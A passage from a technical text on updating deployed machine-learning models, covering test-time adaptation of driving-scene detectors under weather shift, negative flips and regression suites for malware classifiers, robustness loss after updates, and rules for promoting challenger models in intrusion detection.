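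Carmakers can avoid some repeated updating because they know which cabin and camera each car has. They can keep a separate version, or a separate set of final layers, for each combination, so an update for a new van can't damage the version used in an old sedan. This takes more work to maintain and test, and it doesn't help with new drivers or changing light within the same car. For those, the carmaker has to keep recordings from earlier drivers, with their consent, and test every update on each driver's recordings separately.

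## Adapting road-scene models to weather, places and sensors

A carmaker knows which cameras each car has, but not what weather or cities it will be driven in. A road-scene model may encounter several changes in conditions during a single trip. Engineers can train an update centrally and send it to every vehicle, or let each vehicle adjust its own model on the road. Adjusting on the road is faster, but in long tests many self-adjusting models ended up less accurate than the same models without adjustment.

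### What weather and cameras do to a model

Fog lowers contrast, especially for distant objects. Snow covers lane markings and adds bright specks to the image, and at night headlights glare against a dark scene. A new city brings unfamiliar signs and street layouts, while a replacement camera can change the image's colours and sharpness and how large objects appear. These changes can cause an object detector to miss objects or place boxes badly, and a segmentation model to give whole patches of pixels the wrong label, such as "road" for a snowy pavement.

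Leitner, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *Sit Back and Relax*, measured the effect of weather on YOLOv3, a fast object detector. They rendered heavy rain, snow, or fog with 30 metres of visibility onto images from KITTI, a German driving dataset recorded mostly in sunshine. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and averages the result over object classes. A predicted box counted as correct if it shared with the true box at least half of the total area the two covered. The detector, trained only on clear images, scored 90 out of 100 in clear weather, about 65 in rain, and about 18 in both fog and snow. The scenes and the camera were the same each time, so the weather alone caused the drop.

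Updating a model cannot recover what the image lacks, as with a poorly placed cabin camera. By a common definition, an object at the limit of visibility keeps 5% of its contrast. If fog reduces that limit to 30 metres, a car 60 metres away keeps only 0.25%. Rendered fog may hide less than real fog does. In *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Masana and colleagues trained a detector fully on labelled images of the same four conditions, and its average mAP was 97.2. Real fog this thick would probably hide too many objects for a detector to score that high.

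### Updating centrally or on the vehicle

For a central update, engineers collect recordings from many vehicles, have people label them, retrain on old and new data together, and test one model for the whole fleet. This can take weeks, which is too slow for a car that suddenly meets freezing fog. A vehicle can adapt its own model within minutes, but it has limited computing power, little old data and nobody to label images, and each vehicle ends up with a different model.

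*CLAIRE* (Zhang and Mueller) combines the two routes. Its detector has a shared network that extracts features and a "base head" that turns them into bounding boxes. Both are trained centrally. The vehicle trains a second head on a few new images and leaves everything else fixed. For each object, the detector uses the output of the head with the higher confidence. A central update replaces the base head once the central training data include the situations that the vehicle learned from.

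Training the second head took 2.34 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, or about ten minutes for the 260 images in the experiment. Retraining the whole detector took almost 34 hours. The second head slowed detection from 53 to 45 images a second, which is still fast enough for driving.

The gain in accuracy was less convincing. On the new images the head had trained on, recall rose by between 17% and 59%, depending on the class. On images neither head had seen, average recall rose by only 1.1% and precision fell by 3.4%. The images were everyday photographs with correct labels. On the road, the system would have to create its own labels, for instance by tracking a nearby object back through earlier frames. The researchers had not finished that part.

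### Three ways to adapt without labels

The simplest form of test-time adaptation re-estimates the statistics in batch normalisation, a step that many image networks apply after each layer to keep their features on a common scale:

output = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + s

Here x is a feature's value, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, γ and s are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant to prevent division by zero. Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, and a pedestrian's outline gives 18. The normalised value, before scale and shift, is 2. In fog the mean falls to 6 and the standard deviation to 1, and the same outline gives 8. Normalising with the clear-weather statistics now gives −0.5, so later layers may miss the pedestrian, while using the fog statistics gives 2 again.

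Many programs update the mean gradually:

new μ = (1 − ρ) × old μ + ρ × mean of the current batch

With the common setting ρ = 0.1, the old mean's share falls below 1% after 44 updates, which takes 1.5 seconds in a car that updates on every frame at 30 frames a second. If the car is waiting behind a white lorry, the statistics soon reflect the lorry instead of the weather. Small batches also distort the statistics. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) re-estimated them from ten images at a time, and accuracy on one dataset fell from 54.7% to 49.6%. These errors usually pass when the scene changes, because the weights stay the same.

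Entropy minimisation does change weights. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_c × log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. If a model gives an object probabilities of 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.1 for background, H is 0.90. A method called Tent adjusts the scale and shift parameters to lower H. Moving the probabilities to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 lowers it to 0.39, whether or not the object is a pedestrian. If it is a cyclist, the model has reinforced its own mistake, as it would with a wrong pseudo-label. A model can even reach the lowest possible entropy by giving every input the same label with complete confidence. Long runs of similar images make this more likely, since an hour of motorway gives the model many chances to strengthen "car" and almost none to practise "pedestrian".

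The third method tries to slow this down with two copies of the model. A "student" trains to match the predictions of a "teacher" on altered versions of the same images. After each step, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

teacher = m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

With the usual m of 0.999, one bad update barely affects the teacher. But after n updates, the original weights' direct share in the teacher is only mⁿ. After 5,000 updates, or 83 minutes at one update a second, this is 0.7%. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors. The teacher then gives the next student worse labels, so that student makes larger errors, which are averaged back into the teacher.

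### Long tests of adapting models

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier tests were too short to reveal this. The researchers built a stream of 7.5 million photographs, equivalent to 69 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Each image had two artificial defects, such as blur and noise, and along the stream one slowly faded as the other grew stronger. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted model. The table compares accuracy, in percent, on an older test and on the medium-difficulty version of the new one.

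| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Entropy minimisation (Tent) | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| Averaged teacher (CoTTA) | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| Entropy minimisation on selected images (ETA) | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| ETA with a penalty for leaving the original weights (EATA) | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps (RDumb) | 46.5 | 38.9 |

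ETA learns only from confident predictions that differ from its usual ones. It did very well on the shorter test but failed almost completely on the longer one. RDumb works like ETA but restores the original weights at fixed intervals. This works because ETA's accuracy peaks after about 12,500 images and then falls more slowly than it rose, so results are poor for only a short period after each reset.

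Sójka and colleagues later confirmed the problem with averaged teachers. They repeated a sequence of corrupted images 20 times and compared an averaged teacher with a frozen one, whose weights never changed. In the simplest version of the method, the two had similar accuracy after one pass, at 27.3% and 28.8% respectively. Over 20 passes, accuracy was 7.9% for the averaged teacher's student, 31.3% for the frozen teacher's student and 18.0% for the unadapted model. The researchers report that their findings extend to segmentation on simulated drives from day into night.

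Freezing the teacher also has a drawback, because it keeps the student close to the original model. In the full CoTTA method, freezing lowered accuracy over the 20 passes from 52.8% to 35.4%. But on the 7.5-million-image type of test, it raised accuracy from 8.3% to 26.3%. A more slowly averaged teacher (m = 0.9999) beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100. An engineer would therefore need to know how long the model will run before choosing m.

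When the researchers sorted the images so that similar classes appeared together, as they do on a road, accuracy fell with either kind of teacher, but methods with a frozen teacher held up better. Most of these tests use shuffled photographs of single objects, so they may understate the danger on a long drive.

Periodic resets remain competitive with other ways of adapting a model. In the same 2026 comparison, RDumb, which uses such resets, had the highest average accuracy over five long tests with batches of 64 images, at 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With batches of ten, the best frozen-teacher method was more accurate, at 48.8% compared with 46.2% for RDumb.

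Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a model only when it seems about to collapse. Their program averages the model's raw scores over a batch, converts the result to probabilities, and calculates

C = Σ p_c × log p_c

C is entropy with the sign reversed, so it rises when predictions concentrate on a few classes. If C exceeds its running average, the program resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The program resets more layers the further C is above the average.

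The researchers report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hardest version of the long test. This must be a relative figure, since RDumb's accuracy there was only 9.6% in the 2023 study. An empty motorway could set off the trigger by mistake, because correct predictions there fall into a few classes, as they do when a model collapses.

### Switching between stored settings for each weather

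Fog and snow recur, so a vehicle can store the adjustments that worked before and reuse them. Mirza and colleagues' method, DISC, keeps all the weights fixed and stores a set of batch-normalisation means and variances for each type of weather. Switching sets is immediate, and returning to the clear-weather set restores the original model exactly. But DISC needs the current weather type as an input. Using fog statistics in snow made the detector worse than leaving it unadapted, while using rain or snow statistics in other conditions did little harm.

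DILAM, a successor built by Leitner and colleagues, instead stores the scale and shift parameters, which make up less than 2% of the network. Before deployment, engineers train these parameters on unlabelled images of each type of weather until the mean and variance of each layer's outputs resemble those from clear images. On the vehicle, a small classifier recognises the weather from the network's first layers. In the test, it was right on about 90% of single images in clear weather and rain, and a majority vote over eight frames removed the remaining errors.

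The table gives mAP for the same detector, with the individual weather scores calculated from the published running averages.

| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 90 | 65 | 18 | 18 | 47.5 |
| DISC | 90 | 68 | 28 | 25 | 52.7 |
| DILAM | 90 | 80 | 45 | 61 | 68.9 |
| One model trained on labelled images of all four | – | – | – | – | 80.0 |

DILAM more than doubled the fog score, but it was still only half the clear-weather score. A central update trained on labelled images of every condition scored higher on average. Fine-tuning on one weather condition after another caused severe forgetting. After a single pass through the fog images, the fine-tuned detector averaged 30.6 over clear weather, rain and fog, while the unchanged detector averaged 57.5.

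*Boosting Domain Incremental Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) improved the choice of stored parameters. Its selector, SOYO, combines features from the middle and end of the network. It represents earlier conditions as a few statistical distributions, so it needs no old images. The researchers tested it on three driving datasets in turn: BDD100K, Cityscapes, and Cityscapes with added rain. Moving from BDD100K to Cityscapes changes both the cities and the cameras.

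Plain sequential fine-tuning ended with an mAP of 43.6, and SOYO with 51.7. SOYO chose the right parameters 98.2% of the time, and perfect choices would have raised its mAP only to 52.0, compared with an upper bound of 58.5. Better stored parameters would therefore help more on this test than better recognition of the condition. Real roads are harder to sort into categories, since a car may meet wet snow at dusk in a city that none of the stored parameter sets covers.

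### Alternating between city and country

A car that commutes between a city and the countryside faces the same two domains again and again. Houyon, Cioppa and colleagues (2023), in *Online Distillation with Continual Learning for Cyclic Domain Shifts*, studied this case with videos that alternated between motorway and city-centre driving. Their system uses online distillation, in which a small, fast model learns continuously from a large, slow one:

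1. The small model segments every frame, at 30 frames a second.
2. The large model, whose weights never change, labels one frame every three seconds.
3. The program stores these labelled frames in a buffer and trains a copy of the small model on them.
4. About once a minute, the copy's weights replace those of the small model in use.

The original version kept only the most recent frames, so by the end of a 20-minute motorway section the buffer held no city frames. Replay reduced this problem. If each new frame replaces one of 250 stored frames at random, about 20% of the older frames remain after 20 minutes and 4% after 40 minutes.

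The researchers measured mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divided the number of pixels that both models gave that label by the number that at least one did, then averaged the results across classes. With 20-minute sections, replay that favoured the stored frames most at risk of being forgotten raised mIoU from 23.4 to 25.2 overall, and from 19.8 to 23.7 within two minutes of a switch. With 40-minute sections, the gain near switches was larger, from 18.2 to 24.5. Adding either of two common penalties on change made the results worse, probably because the penalties stopped the small model from adapting quickly.

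These scores measure agreement with the large model, so if both models miss a cyclist, the small model's score does not fall. The scores are also low in absolute terms. Still, keeping the large model frozen should prevent the feedback that ruins an averaged teacher, which is consistent with the 2026 results. A central update could avoid the switching problem by training one model on both kinds of road, if the car can run a model large enough to handle both.

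### Limiting a model that changes itself

When a model updates itself while driving, the tests it passed beforehand apply to the version that engineers tested, which is no longer the one in use. Two cars that leave the factory with identical software can react differently to the same pedestrian a week later. Engineers therefore also have to show how much the model can change from the tested version.

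One safeguard is to limit how much adaptation changes a model, but restricting the number of parameters it can change is not enough. Tent adjusts only scale and shift parameters, and its accuracy still fell to 1.4%. A penalty for moving away from the original weights worked better, raising ETA's accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%. But with the same penalty, a different type of network, a vision transformer, was less accurate than without adaptation (38.5% compared with 42.0%). Press and colleagues found that a stronger penalty didn't fix this.

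The strictest way to limit adaptation is to have the vehicle switch only between stored settings, as DISC and DILAM do. With four types of weather there are four possible models, and engineers can test each one in all four conditions, including those it wasn't meant for. They can't test every possible version of a model whose weights can drift to any combination of values.

Resets limit how long errors can build up. The interval mattered little in Press and colleagues' tuning test, where resetting every 500 to 2,000 steps gave accuracies between 46.0% and 46.7%. A carmaker could reset the model at the start of every trip and test the longest allowed period between resets. But a model that adapts with resets can still do worse than one that never adapts. With one network on the hardest images, RDumb scored 8.0% and the unadapted model 9.3%. Resetting during a snowstorm also restores the original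 model, which may be nearly useless in snow.

The third safeguard is a frozen copy that runs alongside the adapting model and can take over. Zhang and Mueller's base head shows that part of this is practical, at about 3.5 milliseconds per image, but their program uses whichever head is more confident. Confidence shouldn't decide which model the car follows, because a collapsing model can be very confident. Sójka and colleagues counted negative flips, cases the original model got right and the adapted model got wrong. The share of flips stayed stable with a frozen teacher but rose in most tests with an averaged teacher.

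That count needs true labels, which a car doesn't have. A car can only measure how often the two models disagree, and in fog the frozen model may be the one that is wrong. None of these studies tested an automatic switch to a frozen model in a moving vehicle. Until someone does, a sensible response to growing disagreement is to stop adapting, either slow down or return control to the driver, and save the images for a central update.

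## Finding what an update has broken

Whichever way engineers update a model, the new version can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Software engineers call a deterioration after an update a regression. To find regressions in a model, engineers have to run both versions on the same labelled examples and compare the answers one by one.

### What average accuracy hides

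*Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes an example from the security company FireEye. Retraining a Windows malware classifier with its own recent mistakes added to the data raised its accuracy from 99.10% to 99.33%. But the new classifier also misclassified 246 files that the old one had got right, about 0.12% of the test set. The accuracy figures imply that it corrected roughly 700 old mistakes, for a net gain of about 460 files. Comparing accuracy alone would have shown the net gain but not the 246 new mistakes.

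The 246 files are negative flips. Cases that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right are positive flips. For a test set of N examples,

negative flip rate (NFR) = (number the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

positive flip rate (PFR) = (number the old model got wrong and the new one gets right) / N

If B is the share of examples that both models get right, the old model's accuracy is B + NFR and the new model's is B + PFR. Subtracting one from the other gives

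change in accuracy = PFR − NFR

Suppose an operator tests both versions of a detector on 10,000 known malware samples.

| | New model catches | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model caught | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model missed | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The share caught rises from 90% to 93%, but the new model misses 300 samples that the old model caught. The negative flip rate is 3% and the positive flip rate is 6%, and the difference between them is the 3-point gain. An update with rates of 0.1% and 3.1% would have the same gain but only 10 new misses. Backward transfer can't distinguish these two updates either, because it is also a difference between averages.

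Papers use different denominators for the flip rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts flips as a share of the cases that the old model got right, which here gives 300 out of 9,000, or 3.3%. The choice matters more when the old model was poor. If it had caught only 1,000 of the samples and the new one lost 300 of those, the rate would be 3% of all samples but 30% of those the old model caught.

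Some flips come from retraining alone. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce about 5.2% negative flips with no change in accuracy. An operator can measure this background rate by training the same model twice, which helps show how many flips the new data caused.

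### Lost detections in Android malware detectors

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured flips over long series of updates. The team, led from the University of Cagliari, used three datasets:

- ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware.
- The extended TESSERACT dataset covers 2014 to 2018.
- AZ-Class has 100 malware families. The model learns ten new families at a time and has to tell them all apart.

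On the first two, the researchers updated a small neural network every three months and tested five continual-learning strategies: replay, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI), learning without forgetting (LwF) and A-GEM. Like replay, A-GEM stores old examples, but it uses them to correct the direction of each training step so that the step interferes less with what the model has already learned. For comparison, they fine-tuned one model on new data only and trained another on all the data so far.

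After each update, the model was compared with its immediate predecessor on every period up to that point. On ELSA, the fine-tuned model stopped detecting 3.17% of the malware per update, on average. SI, EWC and A-GEM lost slightly more, between 3.38% and 3.46%, although they are designed to protect old knowledge. LwF lost 1.48%, and the model trained on all the data lost 1.16%. A linear classifier lost up to 6.44%, and a larger neural network that reads an app's instructions lost 7.08% with fine-tuning.

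The paper's summary describes these figures as shares of "previously detected malware", but its formula divides by all malware. SI caught about 84% of the malware on ELSA, so its 3.40% would be roughly 4% of the malware the detector had caught before.

The rates were much lower for harmless apps, at 0.48% with fine-tuning on ELSA, but there are nine harmless apps for every malicious one. At these rates, in 10,000 apps, the updated model would miss about 32 malicious apps that the old model caught and raise about 43 new false alarms. Checking only malware would miss more than half of the new mistakes.

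The replay results are probably worse than a company would get, because the buffer held only 200 apps. Larger buffers, up to 1,000 apps, cut the flips by nearly half.

### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Positive-congruent training (PCT), which Yan and colleagues introduced for images, adds a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs:

L = L_new + λ × the sum, over training examples, of (α + β·c) × ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

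Here f(x) and f_old(x) are the two models' raw scores for an example, before any conversion to probabilities. The value of c is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. All examples get the weight α, and those the old model got right get an extra weight β.

In Yan and colleagues' main test, which retrained the same image network, PCT cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Dropping the basic weight, so that the new model copied the old one only where the old one was right, left 5.25% negative flips. PCT helped less when the update doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, cutting negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.07%.

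Ghiani and colleagues added the same penalty to each continual-learning strategy. The table shows the percentage of malware from past and current periods that the detector stopped catching per update.

| Update method | ELSA | ELSA with PCT | TESSERACT | TESSERACT with PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.17 | 1.05 | 2.92 | 1.75 |
| Replay | 2.76 | 1.00 | 2.28 | 1.33 |
| LwF | 1.48 | 1.03 | 1.87 | 1.55 |
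| EWC | 3.38 | 1.21 | 2.93 | 1.78 |
| SI | 3.40 | 1.19 | 2.92 | 1.75 |
| A-GEM | 3.46 | 1.76 | 2.83 | 2.51 |
| Training on all data so far | 1.16 | – | 0.54 | – |

The researchers report that PCT "effectively halves" regression. That is fair for ELSA, where PCT cut regression by at least half for most methods, but on TESSERACT it cut regression by 11% to 42%. On AZ-Class the reduction was at most 24%, which fits Yan and colleagues' weak result with new classes.

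PCT made a fine-tuned model worse at catching newer malware, lowering its detection rate from 70.8% to 61.9% on current and later periods of TESSERACT. For every 1,000 malicious apps, each update lost about 8 earlier detections instead of 21, but the model missed 381 apps in total instead of 292. With PCT, the model raised fewer false alarms. On ELSA, its recall fell by less than one point, but the larger neural network's fell from 76% to 64%.

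The weights in the penalty may partly explain this drawback. Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so the penalty was 1.5 times as strong for examples the old model got right as for those it got wrong. If the old model classified a new trojan as harmless, PCT still pulled the new model towards that answer. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar problem with a different approach, in which protecting old classes can leave a model poorly fitted to new ones.

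A low negative flip rate is therefore not enough to recommend an update. An exact copy of the old model has no negative flips, and if the old detector caught few attacks, an update can break few correct detections. Engineers also need the positive flip rate and the recall on recent attacks.

Retraining on all the data produced fewer flips on TESSERACT than any version of PCT and still caught 92% of past and current malware, compared with 81% for fine-tuning with PCT.

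An update can reduce flips without making the model worse at other things. Krisiloff retrained the FireEye classifier with less weight on examples that the old model had got wrong. New mistakes fell from 0.12% to 0.09% of files, and accuracy rose from 99.33% to 99.38%. Krisiloff suggests that some of those examples had wrong labels, so giving them less weight made the training data cleaner. The same weighting could be harmful if the old model made most of its mistakes on real new attacks.

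### Losing resistance to manipulation

An attacker can alter an input to make a model give a wrong answer. Robustness is the model's ability to give the right answer despite such changes, and an update can reduce robustness while improving accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied this with seven published image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist small pixel changes. For each test image, they searched for a change that would fool the old model and one that would fool the new model, and counted a robustness negative flip when only the second search succeeded. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of images flipped.

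PCT made the problem much worse. Over ten updates, it improved ordinary accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points compared with installing the new model alone, and it reduced ordinary negative flips. But the share of images on which an attack succeeded rose by 15 points. In the worst case, ordinary error fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, while error under attack rose from 41% to 84%. The study did not test fine-tuning without the PCT penalty, so some of this damage may come from fine-tuning on unaltered images rather than from the penalty.

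An alternative method includes manipulated images in training. It keeps the new model close to the old one on images where the old one resisted manipulation, and close to a newer robust model on the rest. This improved ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points and left robustness almost unchanged. The tests covered only small images in ten classes, so the numbers don't carry over to malware or road scenes.

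More recent work on malware supports this. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, found that updating detectors with new labels restores accuracy on ordinary samples far more than it restores resistance to deliberate evasion. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that continual-learning methods for malware have not considered such resistance. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) note in *More Is Never Less* that robustness may change with every monthly update, so a test of the first version gives little evidence about the tenth. They propose a detector design that keeps its resistance to one kind of manipulation through updates but loses some ordinary accuracy.

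Engineers should therefore repeat the robustness test on each new version and search that version itself for weaknesses. Stored manipulated samples that fooled the old model are useful for checking old repairs, but they may miss weaknesses that only the new model has.

### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed collection of labelled cases that engineers use to test every new version. It extends the clean reserved set described earlier with cases chosen to cover rare conditions.

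| Part of the suite | Cases to keep | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack families | Several members of each confirmed family, including families that have disappeared | Old attacks get through again |
| Harmless activity | Backups, installers, seasonal traffic | New false alarms on familiar activity |
| Drivers | People of different ages, builds and skin tones, with and without glasses | A repair for some drivers harms others |
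| Lighting and weather | The same behaviour or scene by day, at night, and in rain, fog and snow | Better night performance costs daytime accuracy |
| Devices | Every camera, cabin and sensor still in use | An update for a new van breaks an older sedan |
| Past incidents | The input behind each reported failure, with close variants | A repaired fault returns |

Engineers should report flips separately for each group. Suppose 240 of the 300 newly missed samples in the earlier example belong to one family with 250 members. The overall flip rate is still 3%, but the detector newly misses 96% of that family.

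Each test's result also needs to be stored in full. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on testing learned world models, runs each test under several configurations and warns that a summary can hide changes. For example, a drowsiness clip tested with four cameras might fail only with the fourth before an update and only with the first afterward. The summary would show three passes both times, but drivers with the first camera would be worse off. The paper treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect the case, not as proof of a fault. The stored label may be wrong, for instance.

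No reliable shortcut exists for choosing which test cases to run. Yan and colleagues found that images that became negative flips tended to have uncertain predictions, but uncertainty did not clearly separate these images from others. *No Universal Signal* reports that, for language models, no single signal predicts across updates which answers will get worse.

Like the reserved set, the suite has to stay out of training. When a case fails, engineers can train on similar cases from the same family or driver instead.

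Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a slow loss. If each of ten updates makes the model miss a different 1% of the attacks that the original caught, and no later update recovers them, every update would stay within a 2% limit, but the last version would miss 10% of those attacks. Testing each new version on every case that any earlier version handled correctly solves this problem.

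### How many cases a suite needs

Passing every test proves little if there are few tests. If a model misses a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance that it handles n cases without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Claiming with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% requires this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1%. Since 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below it, the test needs 299 cases without a miss. The same number works for negative flips if the old model got all 299 cases right.

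| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without a miss only about 22% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the required number of cases to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. Engineers have to choose the number of cases and permitted misses before they see the results, because the 95% figure no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the model passes.

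The requirement applies to each group separately. A suite with 299 cases spread over 20 attack families has about 15 per family, and 15 successes support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 18%. Testing every family to the 1% standard would take 5,980 cases. Even then, if all 20 families had a true miss rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 597 cases per family.

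Few operators have that many examples of a rare attack, and near-copies, such as 300 flows from one run of an attack tool, don't count as separate cases. For small groups, the suite can detect a large loss but can't rule out a small one. Stating this limit is better than merging unrelated families to reach 299.

### People and programs that rely on the old model

An update can also cause harm because people have learned when to trust the old model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with paid online workers, who used advice from an AI system to decide whether objects were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also get the right answer without the AI, but earned nothing for it. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing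 on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the AI now made mistakes only on objects they already knew it got wrong, such as small blue squares, and their results improved. For another group, the AI began to make mistakes on objects it had previously got right. These workers earned less than people whose AI was never updated, even though their AI was more accurate. The game simplifies real work, but security analysts and drivers also learn how a system tends to behave.

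Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the 10,000-sample example, the score is 8,700/9,000, or 96.7%. In one of their experiments, a model that predicted deaths in hospital was retrained on 5,000 examples instead of 200. It improved overall, but its compatibility score was only 40%.

Users' habits can cancel out the benefit of a positive flip. If analysts have learned to dismiss alarms about a nightly backup, they may also dismiss the first correct alarm about theft disguised as a backup. They need to know which kinds of alarm have changed, and a list of flips by group shows this.

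Other programs depend on the old model too. Krisiloff gives the example of a system that raises an alert if a web address has a malicious score above 0.9, or if it scores above 0.5 and is on an unreliable blocklist. If an update moves a harmless address on that list from 0.45 to 0.55, its score is still far below 0.9, but the system now raises a false alert. Engineers should therefore count flips in the product's final output as well as in the model's.

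### When a flip is acceptable

Some apparent flips are not mistakes. After a concept shift, the old answer may be wrong, in which case engineers should correct the label in the suite. Other flips do little harm because another part of the product handles the case. Antivirus products, for instance, often recognise exact copies of known malware by their signatures, even when the model misses them. But Ghiani and colleagues point out that signatures fail on slightly modified files, so engineers should test close variants before dismissing such a flip.

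Ghiani and colleagues also suggest that where malware quickly becomes obsolete, detecting new threats may matter more than preventing regression. This is reasonable if the old malware can no longer run, but not if it has only become rare.

The remaining flips differ in severity. Missing ten advertising programs may be acceptable if the update catches 50 new banking trojans, but missing one program that can shut down a hospital may not be. Better results on parked cars can also hardly justify missing a pedestrian at night whom the old model detected. For each group of flips they propose to accept, engineers should record the likely harm, any other protection against it and their reason for accepting the flips, so that whoever decides on deployment can weigh the harm against the gains.

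## Deciding whether the new model should replace the old one

Once engineers know what an update repaired and what it broke, someone has to choose between the model in service (the incumbent) and the updated version (the challenger). Keeping the incumbent can be the right choice even after a correct drift alarm.

### When automatic deployment did harm

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues at the University of Deusto in Spain studied this choice for intrusion detectors in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026). They took one kind of attack from each of three public datasets: port scans from CICIDS2017, reconnaissance from UNSW-NB15 and scanning from ToN-IoT. They built streams of 100 windows with 128 flows each, half of them malicious. In some streams, new traffic gradually replaced old traffic over the first 80 windows. In others, the traffic did not change, and challengers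 arrived at random times.

They tested five rules for handling a challenger:

- Always deploy it.
- Label a small probe, usually 32 recent flows, and deploy the challenger if it is at least as accurate as the incumbent.
- Use the same probe but reject ties (the strict probe).
- Deploy if the two models disagree on at least 15% of unlabelled flows.
- Run a sequential test, which can ask for more labels before deciding.

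They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless flows left alone.

In the original setup, always deploying the challenger could do serious damage, but the challengers had two handicaps. They had to use the incumbent's preprocessing, which scaled the features and compressed them to eight numbers in a way that suited the old traffic. They also trained on 512 flows per class, compared with the incumbent's 2,000. The researchers removed these handicaps one at a time. The table shows how many points always deploying gained or lost compared with never updating.

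| Traffic | Challenger's preprocessing | Training flows per class | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Incumbent's | 512 | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Drifting | Its own | 512 | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| Stable | Incumbent's | 512 | −4.09 | −0.68 | −5.87 |
| Stable | Its own | 512 | −1.74 | −0.65 | −0.38 |
| Stable | Its own | 2,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Under drift, the average harm disappeared once each challenger had its own preprocessing. On stable traffic, it disappeared only when the challenger also had as much training data as the incumbent. The stable-traffic result is unsurprising because a challenger trained the same way on the same kind of traffic is almost a copy of the incumbent.

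The averages also hide occasional large losses. In the ToN-IoT streams behind the −4.95 average, the median loss was 2.4 points, but 7 of the 30 streams lost more than 10.

More training data helped under drift too. Going from 512 to 2,000 flows per class first appeared to add 0.82, 1.66 and 1.00 points on the three datasets. The researchers then found identical flows in both the training and evaluation data. When they repeated the test with all copies of a flow in one or the other, the gains were 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points. The last gain is below the 0.5 points they had set in advance as the smallest that matters. Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, and the share of attacks caught barely changed.

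### What the validation gates added

The probes helped when challengers were weak. On stable traffic with 512 training flows per class, the strict probe beat always deploying by 1.68, 0.51 and 0.34 points, mainly by rejecting updates. In a repeat of this test on CICIDS2017, it deployed 0.23 challengers per stream, compared with 3.70 for always deploying. With 2,000 flows per class, neither probe gave a reliable average gain on any dataset, and under drift the strict probe did 0.34 points worse on UNSW-NB15.

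The probe's small size partly explains this. With 16 flows from each class, one changed answer moves balanced accuracy by 3.1 points, which is more than most of the differences the probe was meant to detect. A small probe can detect a collapsed challenger, but it can't reliably rank two similar models.

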